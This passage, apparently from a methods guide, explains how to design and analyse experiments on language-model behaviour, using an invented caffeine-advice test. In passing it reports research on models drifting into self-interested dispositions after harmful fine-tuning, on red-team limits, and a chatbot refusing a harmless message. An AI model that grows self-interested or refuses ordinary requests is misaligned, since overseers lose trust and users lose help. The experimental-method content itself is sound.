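In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report a much milder decline. The models they tested drafted documents from an outline, with constraints attached to particular sections. On short documents, GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 with the fewest constraints and 0.93 with the most, while the small model GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. The researchers also kept the number of constraints on one section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. Each increase lowered that section's score by 0.4% to 1.5% for four frontier models and by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

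Much of the difference from Vasileva's results comes from the scoring. Goldstein and colleagues report a weighted average of the constraints satisfied, which falls much more slowly as constraints are added than the share of documents that satisfy all of them. The models they tested also did worse when constraints applied to the whole response, as in the caffeine test, and none averaged more than 0.85 on those tasks.

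Models still have trouble following constraints on content. In *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents, including GPT-6 Astra, on longer tasks, the instructions that models violated most often included those about what to say and how to format it.

The multiplication rule doesn't fit the caffeine ladder because the ladder's constraints overlap. Vasileva's strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. A single tip at the end of a reply breaks "facts only", "no recommendations" and "no closing remarks". The caffeine ladder mostly repeats one demand more and more explicitly. As the prompt grows, the advice should therefore become rarer, whereas a ladder of unrelated demands produces more failures.

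### Finding the halfway point

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experimenter runs the same number of trials at each rung and gets these results:

| Rung | Replies with advice | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 70% | 71% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% |

The rate passes 50% somewhere between rungs 1 and 2. A straight line between those two points puts the crossing at 1 + (70 − 50)/(70 − 40), or about 1.67. A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%, uses all five points. The best fit here is

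advice rate at rung *x* = 1 / (1 + e^(1.29(*x* − 1.68)))

The exponent is zero at *x* = 1.68, so the curve reaches 50% at about 1.7. The number 1.29 measures how steeply the rate falls.

The fit treats the rungs as equally spaced, but the step from "facts only" to "no recommendations" need not be the same size as the next one. If the experimenter had inserted an ineffective rung after rung 0, such as "Please answer in English", the halfway point would have moved to about 2.7 without any change in the model. She can use the number to compare two models on the same ladder, but a model with a halfway point of 3.4 isn't twice as persistent as one at 1.7. Most readers will find it more useful to know that fewer than half of the replies contained advice once the prompt ruled out recommendations.

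A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. The experimenter should write the whole ladder in several independent wordings and plot each one separately before fitting one curve to them all. If the advice stopped completely at rung 1 in half of the wordings and at rung 3 in the rest, the average would show a gradual decline that didn't occur under any single wording.

### Controls for length, order and naming

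Each rung makes the prompt longer as well as stricter. To check whether length alone matters, the experimenter can pad the plain question with neutral sentences, such as "This question is about coffee. It is not about tea", until it is as long as the rung 4 prompt. The layout of a long prompt can matter too. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varies the number of rules along with their format and whether they appear in the system prompt or the user's message.

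Kutomanov separated several of these factors in an experiment with GPT-4o mini. The model had to replace certain words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each word. Kutomanov could therefore score every replacement as right or wrong and estimate the effects of text length, word position and number of rules separately. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when the replacements were as dense as possible. A limit on the number of constraints therefore applies only to the kind of task used to measure it.

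The length of the reply needs its own control, because an instruction like "Do not add closing remarks" may reduce advice just by making answers shorter. The experimenter can compare that instruction with a prompt that limits answers to the same typical length but doesn't mention remarks or advice. If advice falls just as much, the shorter length is enough to explain the drop.

The order of constraints in a prompt probably matters little when there are only four. Vasileva shuffled hers and found almost no relationship between a constraint's position and whether models satisfied it. Kutomanov's review does include studies that found an effect. In one of them, models given 150 to 200 instructions broke late ones noticeably more often than early ones.

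The order of the constraints is more important. In the invented results, the ban on closing remarks reduces advice by 25 points, but it can remove only the advice remaining after the earlier constraints. It might have removed far more at rung 1. The experimenter can measure each constraint by itself by adding it alone to the plain question, and can find out how the four work together by testing all 16 combinations, with each one present or absent.

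Rung 2 raises a different problem because it names what it forbids. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the model Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word completion, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of replies when it had been unlikely to choose that word without the instruction, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. A constraint that works on a question that seldom prompts advice may therefore fail on one that usually does.

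Naming the word sometimes backfired. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule and in 13% of those where it obeyed. Some of that gap is expected, because Rana counted a prompt as a failure when the word appeared, and a more probable word is more likely to appear. He concludes that in most failures the instruction didn't suppress the word enough. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also reports a rebound after instructions not to mention something, but it measured the probabilities of single words, not complete replies.

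Vasileva's models, by contrast, avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time overall. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can easily write an essay about renewable energy without one particular word, but Rana's model had to answer in a single word and couldn't use the obvious one.

The experimenter can test whether mentioning advice prompts it by adding "Do not make any recommendations" to a question that almost never gets advice in reply, such as "How tall is Mount Everest?" If advice becomes more common, the added instruction probably prompted it. She can also replace rung 2 with a sentence that describes only what she wants, such as "Stop after giving the amount."

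### Why a model might still give advice at the top rung

If advice still appears at rung 4, the model may be unable to leave it out, may interpret "advice" differently from the experimenter, or may keep adding advice despite being able to recognise and omit it. The last case is called persistence, a term that describes a pattern in the replies, not a motive.

To test whether the model is able to leave out advice, the experimenter can give it a finished reply that contains a tip and ask for the same reply without the tip. If it does this correctly, it can produce an answer without advice. To test whether it misunderstands what counts as advice, she can show it a set of replies in new sessions and ask which ones contain advice. If it doesn't count "Best before 2 p.m.", it may be using a narrower definition than hers.

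Vasileva looks for a similar distinction in the replies. She gives partial credit for near misses, so a 48-word text scores about 0.96 when the target is 50 words, even though it fails the constraint. She interprets high partial credit with a low pass rate as a sign that the model understands the constraint but doesn't maintain it. This inference is weak for some constraints, because a model that ignored the word target could still come close to it by chance.

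Her experiment with repeated attempts helps rule out random slips. When three models had five tries at each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one fully correct answer rose only about two fifths as much as it would have if the tries were independent. The models tended to fail on the same prompts again. On achievable prompts, refusals made up about half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but less than 1% of those by the Llama models.

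Kruthof tested understanding during the conversation by copying the chat after each of the first five turns and asking the model in the copy to restate the original constraints. The answers never went back into the main conversation, so they couldn't act as reminders. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many final proposals departed from the same constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, the share of pressured conversations that ended this way ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B.

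Those figures aren't rates of open defiance. The constraints were still in the context window, so a model could copy them out without applying them as the grader did. In 91% of the cases Claude counted, its score meant the proposal had stretched a constraint, not clearly broken it. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the range was 42% to 99%. People who rated a smaller sample without knowing the model or condition found a clear violation in 8% of the one-message proposals and 37% of those written under pressure.

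## How many sessions and wordings to run, and how to analyse them

An experimenter who can run 300 clean sessions for the caffeine test has to decide how many wordings to divide them among. The best number depends on how much replies vary between sessions with the same wording and how much they vary between wordings.

### Why identical sessions give different answers

Most of the variation between identical sessions comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. But identical requests often get different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced these differences to how busy the server is.

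Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. Its software groups the additions differently for different batch sizes. No text passes between users, so this isn't carryover. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

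Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

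The effect on final answers can be small. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the server load, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%).

### Software that can repeat a reply exactly

Two widely used open-source programs for running models now have a setting that makes replies independent of the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode and lists the models on which the developers have verified it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode. Both modes are set on the server, so people who use a company's API can't turn them on.

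These modes don't work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores a model gives every possible next token, and counted a match only if every bit agreed. With Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM set-ups and one of the two SGLang set-ups matched in every comparison. The other SGLang set-up matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between writing a reply token by token and processing the same text in one go. With Gemma3-4B, all four set-ups had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, but an experimenter who needs exact repeats should check her own model and settings under varying load.

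The two deterministic modes were also slower in tests by Xin and colleagues, taking 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The team's own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

Exact repetition lets an experimenter replay a session to confirm that a strange reply came from the prompt in her records. She can also edit one earlier reply and rerun the rest, as Li and colleagues did, and attribute any later difference to the edit.

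Collecting identical replies doesn't help an experimenter measure how often a behaviour occurs, because 1,000 copies of a reply contain no more information than one. SGLang's deterministic mode can produce such copies even above temperature zero. It uses the random seed 42 unless the request sets another, so 300 requests with the same question could all return the same reply. The experimenter should give each session a different seed and save it. The replies then vary as they normally would, and she can still reproduce each one.

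Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is also a mistake. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 33% to 100%, for an average score of 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%, so the average rises to 75%. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

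### The error of an average over several wordings

The experimenter wants to know the average advice rate over all the reasonable ways of asking her question. She tests *P* independently written wordings in *n* sessions each. There are two sources of error in the rate she observes for any one wording:

- The wording's true rate differs from the overall average. Call the variance of these true rates *B*, for "between wordings".
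- The observed rate differs by chance from the wording's true rate. If a single yes-or-no result has variance *W*, for "within wordings", the average of *n* results has variance *W*/*n*.

The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to *B* + *W*/*n*. Averaging over *P* wordings divides this by *P*:

variance of the average = *B*/*P* + *W*/(*Pn*)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose the average rate is 40% and the wordings' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (invented numbers). Then *B* is 0.10², or 0.01. A yes-or-no result with rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging this over the wordings gives *W* = 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.23. The table shows four ways to divide 300 sessions.

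| Wordings | Sessions per wording | *B*/*P* | *W*/(*Pn*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.01000 | 0.00077 | 10.4 points |
| 12 | 25 | 0.00083 | 0.00077 | 4.0 points |
| 30 | 10 | 0.00033 | 0.00077 | 3.3 points |
| 300 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00077 | 2.8 points |

With one wording, even a million sessions would leave a standard error of 10 points, so adding new wordings often improves precision more than adding repeats. The usual formula for a percentage treats all 300 sessions as independent and gives a standard error of 2.8 points in every row. An experimenter who used it with a single wording would report a range of about 34% to 46%, but the range across possible wordings of the request is about 20% to 60%.

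Wordings take time to write and check, so 300 of them is rarely practical. In this example, the two parts of the variance are equal at 23 sessions per wording (0.23/0.01), and beyond that, extra sessions add less and less precision. Miller gives much the same rule for repeated answers to a test question. The best number also depends on how much effort a wording takes compared with a session. If one wording takes as much effort as running 25 sessions, about 24 sessions per wording (the square root of 25 × 23) reaches a given precision with the least effort.

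*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies a longer version of the formula to simulated data in which three models grade learners' English using four wordings of the instructions. Repeated grades from the same model and wording agreed closely, typically scoring 0.93 out of 1. But a single grade scored only 0.74 on a measure of how well it would generalise to other models and wordings. Running the same set-up five times raised this to 0.78, while running four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the formula and don't describe any real model.

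### When more wordings are not the best investment

The value of extra wordings depends on how much the behaviour varies with wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. Some of the prompts added an example or a creative persona, so the 36% includes the effect of changing the request as well as its wording.

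In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had several models judge whether replies were safe. The choice of judge contributed 44% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the prompt by itself contributed less than 0.5%, so adding judges would improve such a study more than adding wordings. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variance lies.

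The experimenter has to allow for chance when she reads the pilot's results. Suppose she runs six wordings in 20 sessions each and gets advice rates of 25%, 30%, 40%, 40%, 50% and 55%. These rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is about what chance alone would produce if every wording had a true rate of 40%. With 100 sessions per wording, chance would produce only about 5 points, so a spread of 11 would be good evidence that the wordings differ.

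A pilot with few wordings also gives only a rough estimate of *B*. When Kishore simulated a pilot with four wordings, the upper end of the range for the variance between wordings was about 60 times the lower end. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

### What counts as one observation

Turns in one session are not independent, as in the single caffeine chat. An experimenter who asks twelve questions in each of 25 sessions has 25 independent conversations, not 300 independent answers.

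Separate sessions with the same wording are independent only as tests of that wording. In the example above, 300 sessions with one wording give about as much information about the request in general as 22 sessions that each use a different wording, and 12 wordings with 25 sessions each give about as much as 150 such sessions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against treating repeated sessions as different human participants, since they all come from one model with the same weights and training.

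The simplest correct analysis uses one number for each wording, its advice rate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 12 rates divided by the square root of 12. If the standard deviation is 13.9 points, the standard error is 4.0, as in the table. With only 12 wordings, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors each way, from 31% to 49%.

Clustered standard errors do the same job when the groups have different sizes. They are larger than ordinary standard errors when results in the same group tend to resemble one another. Miller calculated both kinds for Anthropic models on existing benchmarks. The clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one on a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage of text, and nearly twice as large on a set of maths problems translated into many languages.

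A mixed model is a regression that estimates an overall rate, a separate adjustment for each wording, and how much those adjustments vary. It can handle several kinds of group at once, such as wordings, topics and graders. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends considering this method for AI tests. It also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to wordings. If the experimenter makes a claim only about her 12 wordings, *B* drops out and the standard error is 2.8 points. The standard error rises to 4.0 points if her claim covers how people in general might ask, assuming her wordings are a fair sample of theirs.

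The right group can be larger than a wording. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured whether training on harmful medical advice made models more self-interested in other situations. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest and had a model write six paraphrases of each. He treated the question as the independent unit because all six paraphrases represent the same situation. To estimate the error, he repeatedly drew 30 questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result using all the paraphrases of each question drawn.

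### Comparing two conditions

To find out whether "Give facts only" reduces advice, the experimenter should test the same 12 wordings with and without the sentence, calculate the difference for each wording, and average the 12 differences. If a wording raises the advice rate equally in both conditions, its effect cancels out. With 25 sessions per wording in each condition and rates near 40%, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, compared with 5.7 for different wordings in the two conditions. If the sentence works better with some wordings than with others, the standard error will be larger than 3.9.

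She can use the standard error to check whether the experiment is large enough before running it. The smallest difference that a standard test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, or about 11 points here. Halving that difference takes four times as many wordings, with the same number of sessions each.

The order of the sessions matters because the service can change during the experiment. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. The experimenter can divide the 600 sessions into 25 blocks, each containing one session for every combination of wording and condition, and use a program to shuffle the 24 sessions within each block. If the provider updates the model after the tenth block, the update affects both conditions and all the wordings equally.

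It also helps to compare a condition with itself, as Hannák and colleagues did with their duplicate account. Kaplan ran every version of his models twice on the same questions. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. A much higher share would have meant that his intervals were too narrow.

People who code the replies should not know which condition or wording produced them. A coder who expects "Give facts only" to work might count a borderline reply as compliant. The experimenter can remove the prompts, shuffle the replies and have two people code a sample separately. A reply may still reveal its condition, for example by beginning "Facts only:", so she should remove such phrases or check whether coders can guess the condition.

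If a language model codes the replies, people should check its coding without seeing its labels. Kaplan labelled 20 replies this way, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more. The coding model's labels matched theirs 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. Its labels were less reliable when a reply was based on a misunderstanding of the question, because the model still assigned it to one of the available categories.

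### Many tests and a plan made beforehand

Sessions cost little to run, so an experimenter can easily make 20 comparisons between wordings, constraints and models. If the tests are independent and none of the effects exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be "significant" at the usual 5% threshold.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of one or more false positives at 5% or less. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest has to be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. Suppose four constraints have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The first two pass, but the third exceeds 0.025 and fails, although it would have passed as the only test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results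 that pass. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison made, including any the user might want to leave out.

Picking out the most striking results afterwards is also a form of multiple testing. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of a set of difficult science questions 100 times per condition. Beginning with "Please" instead of "I order you" changed its accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. A 60-point gap over 100 runs is too large to be chance, but someone who tested only one of those questions could have concluded that politeness greatly helps or harms the model in general.

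Choosing the set-up afterwards can even reverse a conclusion. Messing cites a study of research that used language models to label data. It found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

The experimenter can guard against this by registering a date-stamped plan before she collects the main data. The plan should contain the wordings, the number of sessions, the coding rules, the main comparison and the correction for multiple tests. It should also include a rule for when to stop, because adding sessions until a difference becomes significant produces false positives. The workflow in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) allows registration in stages, so she can develop her prompts in a pilot and then register the main experiment.

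### When a behaviour never appears

If none of 25 sessions contains advice, the true rate could still be about 11%. At a rate *p*, the chance of 25 sessions without advice is (1 − *p*)^25. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

A quick approximation, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of sessions, which gives 12% here.

| Sessions without a case | 95% upper bound |
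|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to tests that try to provoke harmful replies. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts would have about a 12% chance of completing that test without giving one.

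The bound assumes independent trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to check detectors of AI-written text, notes that prompts with a common origin can break this assumption. In the caffeine test, 300 sessions without advice over 12 wordings give a bound of 1% for those wordings. But another wording might bring out advice every time, and finding no advice with 12 wordings is consistent with up to 22% of all wordings doing so (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). The experimenter needs more wordings to rule out rare triggers.

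### When two conditions do not differ

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are the same, because the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect a real difference (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting that threshold beforehand, based on the smallest effect of interest.

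The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above the lower margin, and the other tests whether it is below the upper margin. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. Suppose advice appears in 40% of replies to the plain question and 38% of replies when the experimenter adds "Please answer in English", and the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points. With 12 wordings, the 90% interval runs from about −5 to +9 points. If she had chosen a margin of 10 points, she could call the conditions equivalent. With a margin of 5 points, the result would be inconclusive, because the data are consistent with both no difference and a difference of 9 points.

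Equivalence under one setting may not hold under another. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice only. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. That interval would fall within a 5-point equivalence margin. With reasoning switched off, the model trained mostly on harmful advice scored 30 points lower.

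## What to record, and why word for word

Suppose the experimenter reports after her 600 sessions that "Give facts only" lowers the advice rate from 40% to 25% (invented numbers). A sceptical reader might want to check her analysis, send the same requests again, or test her claim with new prompts. Each of these checks needs different records, and not all of the checks will still be possible if the provider withdraws the model.

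| Aim | Records needed | If the provider withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Check the reported analysis | Every reply, how she coded it, the exclusions and the analysis program | Still possible |
| Rerun the same requests | The exact requests, the served model, all settings and the software versions | Impossible |
| Test the claim with new prompts | The exact claim, the description she gave the authors of the wordings, and the coding rules | Possible only on other models |

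Tests on a successor can't refute a researcher's claim about one withdrawn model, but losing that model matters much less if her claim is about chat models in general. She can avoid losing access by using a model whose weights she can download and keep.

### The fields of a verbatim record

A verbatim record is the complete, unedited text and settings of every request and response. Each field can expose a particular kind of error.

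| Field | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full message list, with the system prompt and each message's role (user or model) | Text left over from an earlier trial, or a forgotten instruction |
| Raw request and response | Changes that her software made without her knowledge |
| Requested model and served model (the exact version that answered) | A change of version partway through |
| Sampling settings, seed and output limit | Copies of one reply counted as separate trials, or replies cut short |
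| Tools and files | An answer taken from a search or a leftover file |
| Timestamps | A condition confounded with the date |
| Session identifier | Two trials that shared a conversation |
| Memory settings | Stored facts about the user |
| Retries | A second attempt that replaced an unwelcome first one |
| Refusals | Refusals counted as replies without advice |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Missing trials that would have changed the result |
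| Grader prompt | A change in scoring that looks like a change in behaviour |

Here is an invented record of one session from the caffeine test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial | 159 (block 7, session 15 of 24) |
| Wording and condition | A, "facts only" |
| System prompt | None |
| Messages sent | One, with the role "user": "How much caffeine does a cup of filter coffee contain? Give facts only." |
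| Requested model | example-model-latest |
| Served model | example-model-2026-10-14 |
| Settings | Temperature 1, seed 70159, output limit 1,000 tokens |
| Tools, files, memory | None |
| Session | New API request with no earlier identifier |
| Sent and received | 2 December 2026, 14:03:07 and 14:03:11 UTC |
| Tokens | 24 in, 36 out |
| Reply | "A 240 ml cup of filter coffee contains about 95 mg of caffeine, though 70 to 140 mg is common. Best before 2 p.m." |
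| Why the reply ended | The model finished |
| Retries | One, after the first attempt timed out at 60 seconds |
| Refusal | No |
| Coding | Grader model with grader prompt 2: no advice. Both human coders: advice |
| Excluded | No |
| Raw files | Request and response for both attempts, with their hashes |

The grader and the human coders classified "Best before 2 p.m." differently. Because the record contains the reply, readers can decide for themselves whether it counts as advice. They could also recode all 600 replies under a different definition, such as one that includes warnings phrased as facts.

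Dutta and colleagues found a scoring problem in their saved replies. A small DeepSeek model had apparently failed 8 of 62 questions in new sessions. Three of the eight replies contained the right answer in a full sentence, but the scoring program accepted only a short answer on its own.

Each attempt needs its own record, including retries, which many programs make automatically. If the program also retries whenever the model refuses or replies in the wrong format, the final data will otherwise contain only the attempts in which the model complied.

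### A rerun that gave a different result

When Dutta and colleagues reran their test of edited histories, Llama 3.2 3B's score with the user's pressure still in the conversation rose from 7 to 16 out of 46. Random sampling doesn't explain the change, because the temperature was zero. The researchers also sent 276 of the rerun's requests three times each, and the three replies to each request were identical.

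Identical repeats show that a result is stable under one set of conditions, but not that an earlier run used the same conditions. To find out what had changed, Dutta and colleagues needed to compare the old requests with the new ones character by character, but they hadn't saved the raw text of the old ones.

Each request included a template for the model's reply with four fields: answer, confidence, whether it was abstaining, and stance. The researchers had saved a tidied copy of each request, which also lost the order of these fields. In a first attempt at the rerun, the software accidentally put them in alphabetical order, so "abstain" came before "answer". A model that fills in the fields in order would then have to decide whether to abstain before writing an answer.

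Dutta and colleagues set those results aside, restored the original order and began saving a hash of each request exactly as sent. The 16 correct answers come from this corrected rerun, so the alphabetical order isn't the explanation. They had also changed how they set the random seeds, which shouldn't matter at temperature zero. Some other difference in the requests or the software is presumably responsible, but nobody can now identify it.

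The main conclusion did not change, because clearing the conversation still helped Llama a great deal in the new run. However, the improvement shrank from 35 questions to 25. With an empty history, Llama answered 42 questions correctly in the old run and 41 in the new one.

### When another version answers

A provider can answer a request with a different model from the one requested. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had several models judge whether 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents were safe. One judge was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of its 112 batches. Twelve of these switches followed a refusal, and two more left other traces in the transcript. In the remaining 36, the only sign was the field in each response that names the served model.

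The switches were also spread unevenly across the three collections of actions. Opus 4.8 judged 68% of one, 44% of another and 30% of the third, so comparing "Opus 5" across the collections would partly have meant comparing two different models.

Yang had planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most often, assuming switches would be rare. That would have discarded half of the 560 actions the judges were supposed to block. Yang instead reported the full results and separate results for each version, and disclosed the change of plan.

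An alias is a general name that the provider can point to different model versions. It doesn't identify the version being tested, even if that version stays the same throughout the experiment. Yang sent 1,638 requests to "deepseek-chat", and deepseek-v4-flash answered all of them. If a methods section gave only the alias, readers would not know which model Yang had tested.

The served-model field may not show every change. Himmelreich's trolley results changed while the reported version stayed the same, so the experimenter should also save any configuration code the provider returns.

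### An audit of saved outputs

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own experiment. He had asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, repeated each request, and ranked eight models by how closely their lists matched from one run to the next. He then examined seven claims and assumptions behind the results.

Only one of the seven claims still had strong support, namely that GPT-OSS 120B was the least consistent of the eight models. When Sarkar repeatedly redrew the prompts at random, it stayed last in 99% of the samples, while the top-ranked model stayed first in only 68%. The top-ranked model's score came from only three prompts.

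Some of the other problems came from choices he hadn't recorded. He had tested some combinations of model and prompt more than once, and had to choose which results to keep. The lists matched perfectly in 28% of all combinations under one reasonable rule but 20% under another, and the choice of rule changed four of the eight models' scores.

In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar had also reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, were inaccessible. He later noticed that his program cut off any request after 60 seconds and recorded it as a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering can take longer than that. He withdrew the claim, but he couldn't confirm the cause because the provider no longer offered those models.

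Sarkar collected his main data between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in the ranking, so most of the study could no longer be rerun.

He could still check much of the analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs. He also used them to compare the models' lists with the rules marked in the prompts. On average, 18% of the items a model said it had copied from the prompt matched nothing marked there. GPT-OSS 20B is missing from part of the analysis because he tested it before adding the option to save raw outputs.

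### When only the description survives

*Observational Log*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a small comparison of "Gemini" and "GPT" using four prompts, each in a fresh session. One prompt, much like the caffeine test, asked only for observable facts. According to the post, GPT went beyond the facts and produced definitions, principles and checklists.

The fresh sessions ruled out one confound, but the post gives no model versions, exact prompts or replies, and it doesn't mention repeating any prompt. Readers therefore can't rerun the comparison or tell whether the difference between the models was more than chance. Without the replies, they also can't check the post's descriptions of them. According to the post, for example, neither model made recommendations, but a checklist may well contain some.

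In another informal test, a biotech scientist opened new accounts with six chatbots in November 2025 and had one session with each. The scientist didn't record version numbers and mostly paraphrased the conversations in notes. Llama refused to help when the scientist wrote "just checking you out" and asked whether it did anything fun, but it answered when the scientist sent the question alone. The scientist suspected that several slightly ambiguous phrases had together been enough to trigger the refusal.

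That may be right, but a model that refuses such messages some of the time could give the same two replies. The second message also came after the refusal, in the same session. Running each message in several dozen clean sessions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The scientist saved one long reply in full. Mistral's chatbot had given different answers to the same question, and it argued that they were consistent while also pointing out that it couldn't remember past conversations. The scientist objected that the chatbot wouldn't need the excuse about memory if its answers were consistent. Readers can judge that objection because they have the chatbot's exact words.

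### Protecting the log from later changes

A screenshot preserves more than a summary, but it usually leaves out the system prompt, the settings and the identity of the model that replied. It may show only part of a reply, and a program can't easily search or recode hundreds of images. Screenshots are useful for recording the settings page of a chat app, which the experimenter may have no other way to save.

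An append-only log is a file that lets a program add entries but not change or delete existing ones. The program records each attempt in the log as soon as the attempt ends. If the experimenter later finds a mistake, she adds a correction that refers to the original entry. Readers can then compare the number of attempts with the number of trials she analysed and see why any attempts are missing from the analysis.

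Missing trials can bias a result. In a second experiment, Sarkar planned to collect 627 outputs but obtained only 557. He points out that the gaps weren't random, because a model that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again.

Hashes make later changes detectable, because altering even a comma in an entry changes its hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the experimenter should publish the final hash somewhere with a reliable date.

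A hash can't be turned back into the prompt, so the experimenter needs to keep the text as well. She also has to hash the request exactly as sent. Sorting the fields before hashing would have given both versions of Dutta and colleagues' template the same hash.

### Private data and hidden reasoning

A raw request can contain the experimenter's API key, which works like a password, so she has to remove it before sharing the file. Records from a logged-in app may also include her name, her location or facts from the app's memory. If real users take part, she needs their permission to keep and share their conversations.

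She can publish a version with personal details replaced by labels such as "[city]" and keep the original in restricted storage. Readers can still use the edited version to check how she coded the replies, but sending it to a model would not be an exact rerun. Replacing a detail with its hash may not protect it, because anyone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but some providers release only a summary of that text or withhold it entirely. The experimenter should save whatever the provider returns and label any summary as a summary. She should also record the reasoning setting and, where available, the number of reasoning tokens.

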